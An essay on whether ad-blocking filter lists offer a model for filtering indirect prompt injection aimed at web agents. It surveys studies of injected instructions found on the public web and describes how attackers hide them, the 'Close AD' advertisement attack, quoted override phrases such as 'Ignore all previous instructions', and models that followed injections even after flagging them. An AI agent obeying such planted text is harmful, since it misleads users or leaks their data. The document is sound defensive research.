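# What the ad-blocking arms race predicts about filters against indirect prompt injection

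## Background: ad blockers, filter lists and instructions hidden in web pages

An ad blocker is software, usually a browser extension, that keeps ads and tracking code out of the web pages a person visits. Most ad blockers work from a filter list, a shared file of rules that a group of editors revises as websites change. Web pages now also contain text aimed at AI systems that read pages for people, written to make those systems do things their users did not ask for. One proposed defence uses rules, as ad blockers do, to remove such text before the AI system reads it. Advertisers and ad blockers have been in conflict for about twenty years, and researchers have measured the contest in some detail, so its record may offer evidence of how well the newer filter might work.

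### What happens when a page loads

When someone opens a web page, the browser requests an HTML file, which contains the page's text and markup describing its structure. That file refers to pictures, fonts, style sheets that set the layout, and scripts, which are small programs that run in the browser. The browser then requests these files too, many of them from servers belonging to a third party, meaning someone other than the site's owner. According to the 2025 edition of Web Almanac's *Third Parties*, a chapter in a yearly survey of web technology, at least 90% of pages used one or more third parties, and the median desktop page made 83 third-party requests.

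Advertising is among the most common reasons for these requests. A publisher typically puts a script from an advertising company into the page, rather than the advertisement itself. The browser fetches and runs that script, which requests further files until one of them delivers the advertisement. Such chains are normal, and the Web Almanac found a median depth of three.

Ad blockers check a page's requests before the browser sends them. AdBlock, a popular extension, compares every request with the filter lists its user subscribes to, and if the address matches a rule, the browser does not download the file. Blocking an advertising script also prevents any requests the script would have made.

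Some advertisements don't load through a separate request that a blocker could stop, because the site has written them into the page's HTML or encoded the picture as text within the page. AdBlock hides these by adding a style sheet that makes the matching parts of the page invisible. *Local Frames* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) lists two further capabilities of current blockers. They can replace a tracking script with a harmless stand-in, so that a site that depends on the script does not break, and they can run small scripts of their own in the page, for example to delete tracking cookies.

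Blocking and hiding look the same to a person, but the difference matters a good deal for software that reads the page's underlying text. A blocked file never reaches the browser. Adblock Plus' *How to write filters* explains that a hidden element stays in the page, where scripts can still find it. The extension has a separate action that removes the element altogether.

### Filter lists and EasyList

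Three kinds of rule make up most of a filter list. A network rule stops a request by its address. An element rule hides part of a page, such as a box with a particular label in the HTML. An exception rule cancels another rule where that rule does damage. In an example from Adblock Plus, a rule against addresses containing "adv" also blocks a legitimate page called "advice", and an exception for "advice" restores it. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2020) reports that the February 2019 version of EasyList, the most widely used list for advertising, contained 47.3% network rules, 44.1% element rules and 8.6% exception rules.

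Rick Petnel started EasyList in spring 2005. According to EasyList's history, he wanted a simple, easily edited list for the Adblock extension, which its developer had practically abandoned. Its successor, Adblock Plus, changed hands in January 2006, and the version released that April processed long lists of simple rules faster than the complicated patterns other lists used. EasyList's simple rules suited the new software, and it became the extension's top recommendation. By January 2009 it had about four million users. Petnel died that April and other volunteers took over. In May 2013 they merged EasyList with Fanboy's List, another large list. EasyList now has four named authors, assisted by a community forum, and works with blockers including Adblock Plus, AdBlock, uBlock Origin and AdGuard. *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of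 active devices using EasyList in January 2019 at more than 173 million.

Alrizah and colleagues describe an ad-blocking system as software, a list and a community. Most of the work of maintaining the list is correcting two kinds of error that community members report. A false positive occurs when the filter removes legitimate content, which can make a menu vanish or stop a video from playing. A false negative, or miss, is an advertisement that gets through. Editors fix a false positive by deleting or narrowing a rule or by adding an exception, and they fix a miss by adding or widening a rule.

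### How instructions in a page reach an agent

An agent here means an AI system that reads web content and acts for a user, for example by clicking, buying or sending messages. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas are browsers with built-in agents. Each agent is built around a large language model, a program trained to continue a text.

The surrounding software assembles that text, starting with the developer's standing instructions, then adding the user's request and, once the agent has opened a page, the page's contents. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts what should come next. If it predicts a command, such as a click or a search, the software carries it out, appends the result and runs the model again. A stranger's sentence on a web page therefore ends up in the same sequence as the user's request.

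Indirect prompt injection exploits this arrangement. Someone places instructions in content that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's request. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, illustrated this with a harmless test page, a fake council page about bin collections that gave the price of an annual subscription as £52. The page contained six hidden instructions, one of which asked any AI assistant to tell the user that the subscription was free. Saxton ran the page through text extractors, which turn HTML into plain text for a model. The extractors ignored the styling that made some of the passages invisible, and four of the six instructions came out as ordinary text, indistinguishable from the collection days. The extractors dropped the other two, which were in an HTML comment (a note to developers that browsers do not display) and in an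 image's text description. This is one person's test of one page, and other agents read pages differently, some of them from screenshots. Still, it shows why hiding an element is enough for a human reader but may do nothing for an agent.

A language model cannot simply treat page text as information and the user's text as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem to a weakness databases once had. An attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would execute it. Developers can reliably prevent this by passing their own command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation inside it, because it predicts the next token from all the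 tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can mark which passages come from outside and train models to give those passages less weight. David C considers both measures useful but sees them as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem.

A model may not obey an instruction that reaches it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) had 13 models summarise pages containing instructions collected from the public web. Compliance peaked at 8%, but the instructions were used as found, without being tuned to the models tested.

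The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people usually pictured a user typing something devious into a chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first academic description of the indirect form. They pointed out that once an application fetches outside material for its model, an attacker doesn't need access to the application and can plant text where it is likely to find it. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and compared processing fetched text to running a stranger's program. They also anticipated that an attacker could evade filters by encoding the instruction, putting it in an image, or planting only a short first instruction that sends the model elsewhere for the rest.

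### Forms a filter for agents can take

For prompt injection, the closest counterpart to the network rule is a list of bad sites. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a report on injections it had observed on real websites and included a list of links to them, which a browser or an agent could refuse to open. Such a list works when the whole site is hostile. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with a different case, in which a user asks for a summary of a long forum thread and one comment deep inside it contains the instruction. The list is of little use there because the comment has the same address as the material the user wants.

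A filter can instead remove parts of the page, as an element rule does. Agent Browser Shield, a free extension from PixieBrix, does this for agents, and PixieBrix's *Agent Browser Shield* page labels it an alpha release. PixieBrix's *Rules reference* describes 28 rules, most on by default. Some delete HTML comments and text that a person could not see, such as white text on white or characters of zero size. Others hide whole categories of content written by strangers, including comment threads and product reviews, whether or not anything in them is suspicious. One documented compromise is that the rule against hidden text skips any element that the page hides with the style setting "display: none", because menus and tabs use the same setting while they are closed. Saxton hid one of the six instructions that way.

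The same extension also compares page text, titles, descriptions and certain labels with a set of known injection patterns, and hides or deletes any matches. PixieBrix does not publish the patterns in its documentation, whereas anyone can read EasyList. Phrase matching takes little compute and works well on text that attackers copy from one another with small changes, but it cannot distinguish an instruction from a discussion of one. Khodayari and colleagues searched half of a monthly crawl of the public web for 3,963 injection phrases and got 27,860 matches. On inspection, 12,075 of them (43%) were real injections; the benign matches included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Any phrase filter could also wrongly flag Unit 42's report, which reproduces malicious instructions to explain them and opens with a notice that AI agents should not follow them. David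 C objects that phrase lists miss injections, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways.

The remaining form is a classifier, a model trained to label content as unwanted or harmless without hand-written rules. Zhang and colleagues cite PromptGuard-2, a family of small models trained on malicious and harmless examples, and propose their own classifier, which checks web content before the agent acts on it. A classifier may recognise wording that no list contains, but it needs training data and computing time, and its errors are harder to trace than a rule's.

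These forms combine easily. PixieBrix uses removal and phrase matching together, and Zhang and colleagues clean up the raw page before they classify it.

### What it means to keep pace

No filter catches everything, so whether a list "keeps pace" has to be a matter of degree. Four quantities describe it.

The most obvious measure of a filter is the share of unwanted content it catches. That share means little without the false positives, because a filter that blocked every page would catch everything. Adblock Plus tells people who write their own rules that a shorter pattern catches more, and that a pattern covering a whole site removes the articles along with the banners.

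The third quantity is the update delay, the time from the first appearance of unwanted content to a working rule on users' machines. In that time, somebody has to notice the content and report it, an editor has to write the rule, and each user's software has to download the updated list. A list can catch nearly all content that is a month old and still fail against content that changes every week. The fourth quantity is upkeep, the labour and computing needed to hold the other three steady. If attackers can change their text with less effort than editors need to change the rules, upkeep rises until the editors fall behind or give up.

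Researchers have measured all four for advertising, mostly between 2015 and 2021. Measurements for injected instructions are recent and patchy. The advertising record can serve as evidence by analogy, but only where the two problems share the structure that produced the result. Both involve unwanted material inside ordinary web content, a shared file of rules, and opponents who can alter their material in response. They differ in other ways. For example, the reports that lead to corrections in EasyList come largely from people who saw an advertisement and complained, but the user of an agent may never see the text that misled it. Figures for how quickly EasyList's editors respond to reports therefore apply to a filter for agents only if someone else or an automated check notices the injected text.

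## What a filter rule can match

A filter rule matches a recognisable feature, such as an address, a label in the HTML or a string of words. Editors of ad-blocking lists can often use the address, because one advertising company often serves many sites from a single address. Most injected instructions arrive from the same address as the page around them, so a filter for agents has to rely on other features, each of which causes its own errors.

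### How a blocker checks a page

Snyder and colleagues describe the order in which most blockers using EasyList check a request. The blocker first applies a few fixed conditions. For instance, it never blocks the page the user asked for, only files that page then requests. Next, it compares the address with the exception rules and allows the request if one matches. Otherwise, it checks the network rules and blocks the request if one matches. It allows requests that match neither kind of rule.

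In 2018 the network rule `||betrad.com^$third-party` blocked a script at `c.betrad.com/geo/ba.js`. The Adblock Plus guide explains the notation. The two bars match a domain name and its subdomains, such as the "c." in this address. The caret matches a separator, which is any character other than a letter, a digit, an underscore, a hyphen, a full stop or a percent sign. The rule matches the script's address because a slash follows "betrad.com", but it would not match `betrad.com.ar`, a different domain. The dollar sign introduces conditions. Here, `third-party` limits the rule to requests from pages on other domains, so someone who visits betrad.com itself still receives its files.

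An exception rule is written like a blocking rule with two at signs in front. For example, `@@||example.com^$document` turns off all blocking on a site. The blocker checks exceptions first, so one exception overrides any number of blocking rules. A careless exception in an ad blocker lets some ads through, but in a filter for agents it would leave a site unchecked, and anyone able to post there could exploit that.

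Element rules act on a page after the browser receives it. `example.com##.ad-banner` hides everything on one site that has the class "ad-banner". A class is a name that developers give to elements so they can style them together. Without a domain in front, the rule applies to every site and is more likely to hide something legitimate. Element rules can also match text. `example.com#?#aside.card:has-text(Ad)` hides any card in a sidebar that contains "Ad". Ad blockers therefore already match phrases, but Adblock Plus advises authors to limit such rules to as few domains and elements as possible because they take longer to run. A phrase rule against injected instructions would have to search most of the text on every site.

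To keep a site working, Adblock Plus replaces a blocked script with an empty file of the right type, while the replacements in uBlock Origin and AdGuard, according to Ukani and colleagues, define the objects that the site's own code expects. Replacements also make the blocker harder to detect, because some sites request a bait file to see whether it loads. Blockers can also run small scripts in the page, which Adblock Plus calls snippets. Because snippets execute code, Adblock Plus accepts rules for them only from the user's own settings and from one reviewed list.

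### Why one rule can cover many sites

The betrad rule contains no information about the pages where the script appears. If an advertising company serves ten thousand sites from one domain, list editors can block it on all of them with one line. According to Ukani and colleagues, 2,294 EasyList rules used the third-party condition in August 2024.

A rule can also match the names that sites commonly give their ad folders. In September 2010 EasyList added the rule `.com/ads/$image,object,subdocument`, which blocks images, plug-in content and embedded pages from a folder called "ads" on any .com domain. Snyder and colleagues recorded 748,330 matches for it when they applied the list to 10,000 sites over 74 days in 2018. About 90% of the network and exception rules matched nothing in that time, and a few broad rules accounted for most of the matches.

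Tracking companies can avoid using a shared address by having each site serve their code from its own domain. *From Third-Party to First-Party*, a 2026 study of such tracking, detects it by the parameter names in request addresses, which tend to be the same wherever a site installs the same tracking software. The study turned characteristic combinations of these names into 181 rules that Adblock Plus can read, each of which matches the names in any order. The version of EasyList used in the study has about 500 times as many rules. A rule can therefore work without a third-party address if the unwanted requests have something else in common.

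A filter rule can seldom identify injected instructions by their address. Khodayari and colleagues attributed 78.4% of the 15,387 instances they confirmed to the site's own operator, 20.1% to contributors such as people posting jobs on a platform, and 1.4% to comments and similar user contributions. All of these came from the site's own server, so a rule restricted to third-party requests would miss them. The figures leave out most advertising, however, because the main data source, Common Crawl, saves pages as the server sends them and does not run the scripts that fetch advertisements.

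Some instances do have a counterpart to the parameter names, a header field name that a rule could match without examining the text. About half of all instances were in HTTP headers, the lines of information a server sends ahead of a page, and 6,535 of those 7,887 used a field named "X-AI". Adblock Plus can already test a header in Firefox, but only to decide whether to block the whole response. An agent that works from the displayed page doesn't receive the headers, so such a rule would mainly protect software that passes the server's raw response to a model. Many injections also have wording in common.

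### Matching the site

A filter can list the sites an agent must avoid or the sites it may visit. Eric Lawrence (September 2025), in *AI Injection Attacks*, argues that neither list is enough. He works on SmartScreen, a Microsoft service that stops people from opening known phishing, malware and scam sites. He thinks agents should have the same protection but calls it "wildly insufficient", because new bad sites appear all the time and a site that carried out prompt injection would probably not be detected at present.

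He objects that nobody has a list of trusted sites. The closest thing SmartScreen has is a list of high-traffic sites, which its operators consider unlikely sources of the particular threats the service covers. Many of those sites also display comments, advertisements and snippets from elsewhere, so even a site that deserves its reputation can pass on instructions written by a stranger.

Lawrence gives no figures, but Khodayari and colleagues' figures fit the second point. In their Common Crawl sample, 2,124 injections were in material that contributors had posted on 25 hosts. Blocking those hosts would have removed all of these injections, but also everything else posted there. The case for a blocklist is better where operators had placed the instructions themselves, since 179 hosts accounted for 9,731 instances. Users would still lose access to the sites, though, and many of the operators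 seem to have been trying to deter scrapers rather than harm visitors.

An allow-list can be limited to the sites relevant to a task, rather than include every site judged trustworthy. According to Google, a separate component in Chrome decides which origins (roughly, site addresses without the path to a particular page) are relevant to each task, and Google's Gemini model is allowed to read only those. If a page embeds a frame (a second page displayed inside the first) from an unlisted origin, the model does not receive the frame's contents. The command-line tool agent-browser uses a cruder, fixed list of domains, and blocks both navigation and page requests for files outside that list.

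This deals with part of Lawrence's objection, because it can remove an advertisement in a third-party frame and keep the trusted page around it. But it can't separate a comment from an article from the same origin. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) also point out that users may want the embedded material, for example when they ask for a summary of everything on a page. PixieBrix's extension has a rule against all frames from other origins, but the rule is off by default because it would interrupt payments, sign-ins and videos.

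### Matching parts of the page

Twelve of the 28 rules in PixieBrix's Agent Browser Shield deal with injected instructions. Four remove text that a person would not see, including invisible Unicode characters and passages meant for browsers with JavaScript turned off. Another four hide material by its source, covering comments, reviews, embedded social media posts and, if the user turns the rule on, frames from other origins. The last four match phrases, and one of these checks the structured data that sites publish for search engines.

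Of the remaining sixteen rules, some mask card numbers and passwords, and some counter manipulative shop design, for instance by changing a button's text from "No, I'd rather pay full price" to "No thanks". Others remove footers, cookie notices and advertisements to reduce what the model has to process. According to PixieBrix's *Install*, a company can choose its own default rules when it builds the extension, and each new browser session then starts with them.

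Unlike phrase lists, rules against invisible text can match an instruction whatever its wording, because they depend on a difference between what a person sees and what an agent reads. Khodayari and colleagues counted the methods used to hide instructions in displayed parts of pages, and many instances combined several. The most common was text in a colour close to its background (2,397 instances), followed by text covered by another element (1,860), text outside the visible area (1,802) and tiny text (1,358). PixieBrix documents rules for text that matches its background colour, off-screen text and zero-size text, but not for text covered by another element.

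PixieBrix does not remove elements with the setting "display: none", but this gap seems minor by comparison. Khodayari and colleagues found only 281 instances that used either this setting or a related one that PixieBrix does remove. That could change if attackers begin writing for this particular filter.

A second exemption, which may matter more, is for text intended for screen readers, which the extension keeps because shops such as Amazon put prices there. The extension recognises some of this text by class names such as "sr-only", which anyone who writes a page's HTML can use. Another PixieBrix rule uses that name for hidden search tips it adds for agents, so that the hidden-text rule leaves them in place. An injected instruction with the same class name would also stay on the page, unless it contained a known phrase.

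A filter that hides content by its source doesn't need to recognise injections, but it also hides everything else from that source. PixieBrix's rule hides the text of product reviews and keeps the average star rating, so an agent can't find out whether customers think a kettle is noisy. The rule supports only Amazon and Walmart by name, so it misses reviews on other shops that don't use the standard review markup.

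### Matching words and meaning

Other extensions match phrases. The store page for *ClawSentinel Guard* advertises more than 500 patterns in eight categories, including data theft and tampering with an agent's memory. *SafeBrowse AI Security* advertises more than 50 and blocks the whole page when one matches. It also advertises a detection rate of 100% "against common attack vectors", which means little unless we know which attacks count as common. Both collections are small compared with EasyList, which had 71,217 rules in February 2019, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because one pattern can cover many wordings.

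PixieBrix's rules may also be slower to change than an ad blocker's. An ad blocker downloads its lists separately from the program, while PixieBrix keeps its rule definitions in the extension's source code and packages them with each release. Its store listing dates the last update to June 3, 2026.

An editor might build a larger set of phrases the way Khodayari and colleagues built their search terms. They collected phrases from research papers and incident reports, identified recurring patterns, and substituted alternatives for individual words. For example, they made versions of "Ignore previous instructions" with "all" and with "commands". The method covers small changes of wording, but the researchers acknowledge that it may miss instructions that are indirect, disguised or not in English.

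They also found that a phrase's location helps show whether it is an injection. They accepted every match in an HTTP header as genuine, because there is no reason for a standard header to contain such a phrase. Matches inside code samples were often harmless. A phrase rule that also checked location could therefore make fewer mistakes, much as the third-party condition makes an address rule safer. PixieBrix instead adjusts the action, so when a phrase appears in structured data, the extension empties that field and keeps the price, stock status and rating.

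A filter cannot identify every instruction by its location, and it needs a trained classifier to tell the remaining ones from text that discusses such instructions. Even with a good classifier, people would disagree about how to classify some passages. For example, a website's owner may ask any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word, so that the owner can spot automated submissions. The owner has a legitimate reason, but an agent's user may not want the agent to comply.

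### Instructions delivered through advertisements

If an advertising network will deliver the instruction, an attacker does not need to control a website or even post on it. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents built on models that read both text and images. The study assumed an attacker who knew neither the agent nor the user's task and could supply only text, an image and a link, as an ordinary advertiser can. It counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the advertisement, and did not test what an attacker could do on the page that followed.

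The test advertisement was headed "CRITICAL NOTIFICATION". According to its text, it was blocking content the agent needed for its task, and the agent had to click a button labelled "Close AD" to remove it. In 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of test websites for agents, GPT-4o clicked in 93.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 in 66.7%. Both models had a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that browsers produce for screen readers.

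Among the comparison advertisements, an ordinary one for coffee attracted no clicks. Neither did one that told the agent to disregard all prior instructions and click, which is the kind of wording that phrase lists contain. The successful advertisement had no such phrase and presented the click as a step towards the user's goal. These results come from two models that are now old, and other phrasings of the direct command might have worked better. Still, they suggest that a phrase filter can miss effective attempts even if it catches crude ones.

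GPT-4o completed its original tasks about as often with the malicious advertisement (45.8%) as without it (44.9%), so a user who looked only at the outcome might notice nothing wrong. General advice to ignore advertisements left the click rate above 92%. Placing a specific warning about the "Close AD" button next to the user's request reduced it to 56.9%.

Wang and colleagues did not test an ad blocker, and their setup would not have tested one fairly, because a mock advertising server inserted the advertisement directly into the page through the browser's debugging interface. The browser therefore made no request to an advertising network that a network rule could block. The setup also does not show whether a real network would have accepted the advertisement. If one did, and delivered it from its usual address, an existing EasyList rule for that address would keep it from reaching the agent.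 The rule would not need to distinguish malicious advertisements from harmless ones, because it blocks both, and most users would not miss the harmless ones.

That protection depends on the route an injected instruction takes. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, treats advertisements as one of four places for such an instruction, alongside ordinary page content, pop-ups and notices. Its advertisements include promoted cards, which a shop can serve from its own domain. PixieBrix removes sponsored results on Google, Bing and Amazon, and deletes advertisements from some large networks. For other networks, it reuses about 13,000 element selectors (the part of an element rule that identifies what to hide) from EasyList. These only hide the advertisement, so blocking the request is safer for an agent that reads the underlying HTML.

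### One page with three instructions

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out whether a kettle is quiet and order it if so. The shop's page contains three instructions. A banner from an advertising network uses the "Close AD" wording. The shop uses white text on a white background, beginning "Ignore all previous instructions", to ask the agent to describe the kettle as the best available. In a visible review, a customer praises the quiet motorless design and says assistants should order from another address because this shop no longer has stock.

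| Rule | Banner from an advertising network | Hidden text in the shop's HTML | Visible text in a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for the whole shop | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Network rule for the advertising network | Stops it before download | No effect | No effect |
| Site rule against the shop | Removes it with the shop | Removes it with the shop | Removes it with the shop |
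| Element rule that deletes its target | Removes the banner | Removes it because of its styling | Removes all the reviews |
| Replacement script | Supplies an empty advertising script | No effect | No effect |
| Phrase rule | Probably misses it | Catches it | Probably misses it |
| Classifier | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it, or remove honest advice |

The banner is the easiest to deal with. A network rule stops it, and a replacement script prevents errors if the shop's code expects the advertising script to load. Neither affects the other two instructions, which arrive in the same file as the kettle's price.

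One rule matches the styling that hides the text and another matches its familiar opening phrase, so the shop would have to both reword the text and make it visible to evade them. A rule tied to that one element's class name would be more fragile, since the shop could rename the class.

The review has no separate address, suspicious styling or familiar phrase. Deleting all the reviews would remove the instruction, but also the customers' comments on noise, which the agent needs to answer the question. A narrower filter would have to keep the remark about noise and remove the advice about where to order, but it could not determine from the wording alone whether the shop had run out of stock.

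## Injected instructions measured on the public web

In the kettle example, a phrase rule catches the shop's hidden text but probably misses the banner and the review, so the value of a maintained list depends on which kinds of injection agents encounter. Several groups searched public websites for injections in 2025 and 2026. Most of what they found was crude, repetitive text, much of it apparently meant to annoy or detect bots. A list could match a good deal of this text. However, most of the searches started from known phrases, and some of the attempts to take money look quite different from the rest.

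### The search of Common Crawl

Khodayari and colleagues searched half of Common Crawl's October 2025 edition, a total of 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (named servers such as www.example.com). They added results from Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan IP addresses and so find many servers that no web page links to.

The researchers treated each phrase match as only a possible injected instruction. They extracted the 1,000 characters around each match and grouped matches with the same phrase, surroundings and position so that they could label a repeated passage once. They inspected the groups by hand, except for matches in headers, to decide whether the text worked as an instruction to a model or only quoted or explained one. Two reviewers split the work and cross-checked 200 entries from each share.

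The researchers confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Common Crawl supplied 12,075 of the instances but only 285 of the hosts. Nearly all the other hosts came from Censys and Shodan, where they searched for the phrases directly, so those results are weak evidence of how common injections are. In the Common Crawl sample, about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 had a confirmed injection. Rates were lowest among the 10,000 most popular sites, though they were elevated for job listings, shopping and web hosting even at some of the higher ranks.

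### How often a phrase match is wrong

The 43% share of real injections among the Common Crawl matches is too high for a filter that reads page text, because it includes 5,408 matches in headers, which the researchers automatically counted as real. Without those, about 30% of the matches were real (6,667 of 22,452).

The phrases matched text on 999 hosts, and on 714 of these every match was harmless. Blocking every host with a match would therefore block more than twice as many harmless hosts as hosts with an injection. Deleting only the matched passages would do less damage, but it would still remove text from tutorials, code samples and news reports.

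Few people would notice, however, because only about one page in 112,000 had only innocent matches, and blocking those pages would mainly affect people who use agents to read about prompt injection. The rarity of real injections is a bigger problem for classifiers, which can also make errors on pages without a suspicious phrase.

Google had the same difficulty in its sweep of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. Simple searches returned mostly research papers, educational posts and security articles. Google therefore used phrase patterns only to select candidates, used its Gemini model to assess whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's narrative, and had people review the results.

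Common Crawl, which runs the archive, found a similar result on a smaller scale. Its *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files that websites publish to describe themselves to language models. Ten files matched the strictest test for injections, and four of them contained genuine injections. Three of the six false matches came from a blog and a software manual that explained the control codes used in chat models. The other three contained the words "you are now" in an ordinary page description.

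### How much of the wording repeats

Khodayari and colleagues measured repetition by replacing numbers and random strings with placeholders, then grouping instructions whose main words overlapped by more than 75%. This produced 363 templates, of which 54 covered 95% of all instances and 144 occurred only once.

An editor might need fewer than 54 rules, because the ten templates found on the most pages account for 73% of all instances. Seven of those ten begin with "Ignore all previous instructions", and a single rule against that phrase would match at least 65% of the instances the researchers confirmed. The most common template follows that phrase with a request for random numbers and appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

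But an ad-blocking rule is valuable because it works on many sites, and the repetition is less impressive by that standard. Five of the top ten templates supplied 4,274 instances, but each appeared on only one or two hosts. One host, for example, had 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the user to a different website. A rule for that site would work as well as a rule matching the phrase, and the phrase rule might never match anywhere else.

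Another template, an instruction to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. Its counts are almost identical to those for a header named "X-LLM", so it may come from one server configuration that many hosts share. Common Crawl supplied only 285 hosts, so at least 733 of the 1,018 came from Censys or Shodan. An agent following links and search results may never visit most of those.

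The rare templates matter out of proportion to their number. Only 13 of the 15,387 instances tried to steal data, so a list could cover 95% of instances and still miss all 13.

### Headers aimed at AI

A more recent scan supports the view that injections in headers are rare on ordinary sites. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems, 30 attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. Most of the sites that did not attempt an injection pointed agents to a resource such as an llms.txt file.

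Twenty-four of the 30 sites used the header name "X-AI", so a narrow rule against that name would have caught most of the attempts. Andrews calculates that a broader detector, looking only for AI-related header names, would have wrongly flagged 910 sites whose headers were not addressed to AI. It would also have flagged thousands that were only giving directions.

The directions are also a risk, because they send an agent to content that nobody has checked. So far that content seems mostly harmless. Signals Corps, the company that published Andrews's scan, found injection attempts in the llms.txt files of two of 113,457 sites.

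### Who places them and why

Site operators placed more than three-quarters of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. The researchers inferred each instruction's purpose from its wording and gave some more than one label, so the counts below add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
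| Protection of content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this text |
| Detection of bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a given phrase in the reply |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the task and do something unrelated |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the two can be hard to tell apart. One example they class as protection tells the model to return random numbers and adds that anyone training on the site gives up their intellectual property. A site owner who wants to keep scrapers away could easily have written either kind. The instructions mainly targeted crawlers and scrapers that collect text in bulk, but a person's shopping agent may encounter them by accident.

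The motive matters more to the people who maintain a filter list, who have to decide what counts as unwanted, than to a user who asks for a summary and gets random numbers. Google found website authors who asked AI systems to add useful context to a summary, and classed these requests as benign. Some of the bot-detection prompts have legitimate uses in job applications, where they serve much the same purpose as anti-adblock scripts. Site owners who only want to keep their text out of training data might accept another way of refusing, which gives the two sides something to negotiate.

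Security teams have begun to use injections too. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) describes deceptive prompts that lure attackers' agents into decoys and dead ends. In tests, these prompts cut attack success by up to 91%. A public filter list that removed them could protect attackers' agents along with everyone else's.

Promotion probably resembles advertising more than the other purposes do, since the person who places the instruction gains when an agent recommends a product. The 1,521 promotional instances included 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts by job candidates to impress automated screening systems. One of these told the system to award the candidate full marks and subtract five points from everyone else.

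### Where they are and how long they last

Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of the instances as invisible to people. Most of the instances (10,779) were in places that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments and data for search engines. The other 4,608 were in HTML elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, styling hid 2,703 of these, 236 were visible, and most of the rest had disappeared.

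A filter list that is slow to update can still be useful if injections stay in place for months. The researchers looked up the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Among pages with a copy from about three months earlier, 93.1% already had an injection, compared with 77.3% at six months and 65.8% at a year. An editor who took several weeks to add a rule would still have been in time for most of these pages.

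That probably overstates how long a typical injection lasts. The researchers started with pages that contained an injection in October 2025 and looked at older copies of them, and a search on any single date is more likely to find an injection that lasts two years than one that lasts a week. The calculation also excluded new pages, such as recent job advertisements, because they had no older copies.

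The injections appeared less stable when tracked forwards from the crawl. By January 2026, about three months later, 1,583 of the 4,608 instances in HTML elements (34%) were gone. Some listings had expired and some forms had changed. A few sites may also have shown the researchers' automated browser a different page, although the researchers reloaded pages in an ordinary browser to check. Estimating the tolerable update delay would require following new injections from the day they appear, which nobody has yet done.

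### Whether models obey them

In their summary test, Khodayari and colleagues ran the 13 models on 100 distinct instructions with four versions of each page, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs (1.6%). The highest rate, 8%, came from small models reading plain text. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%).

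Compliance varied with the format of the page. Across all models, it was 3.9% on plain text, 1.1% on HTML and on structured snapshots of the displayed page, and 0.2% on the raw server response. The researchers think markup helps a model recognise that a passage was hidden or out of place. Errors explain part of the difference, because HTML and raw responses were often too long for the model, and between a fifth and a quarter of those runs ended in errors. But snapshots rarely caused errors and still had lower compliance than plain text. A filter should therefore look for injections before it strips the markup, since a model may be more likely to follow any that remain once the markup is gone.

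The closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and the small models in 4.8%. In six cases, a model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates apply to summaries by models that had no tools and could not buy or send anything. A user's phrasing can also raise the risk. Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models noticed instructions in test headers but did not act on them by default. When the user had asked them to do as the site directed, they complied in seven of nine runs.

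### What a search by phrase leaves out

Khodayari and colleagues' figures on repetition are partly circular. They found injections by searching for known phrases, so everything in their collection contains one. Testing a phrase list on that collection is like running EasyList over the web, counting only what it blocks as advertising, and concluding that it misses nothing. The 54 templates cover 95% of the injections that use known phrases, but nobody knows what share of all injections they cover.

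The same problem affects Khodayari and colleagues' finding that 99% of instances were instructions to replace the model's current task. They suggest that defences should look for such override wording first. But they drew their search terms largely from research and reports on attacks of that kind, so their search would probably miss an advertisement that offers to help the agent finish its task, like the "Close AD" banner.

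The false-match figures measure what happens when someone applies these phrases to ordinary pages, as a phrase filter would, so they don't have this weakness. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the harm a phrase list might cause than about the share of injections it would catch.

The researchers describe their count as a lower bound because other injections were outside the search. A site can use cloaking to show an injection only to agents and give Common Crawl's crawler a clean page. The archive has little from social media feeds or pages behind a login, where an agent might read messages from strangers. The search also covered only text, so it could not find instructions inside images.

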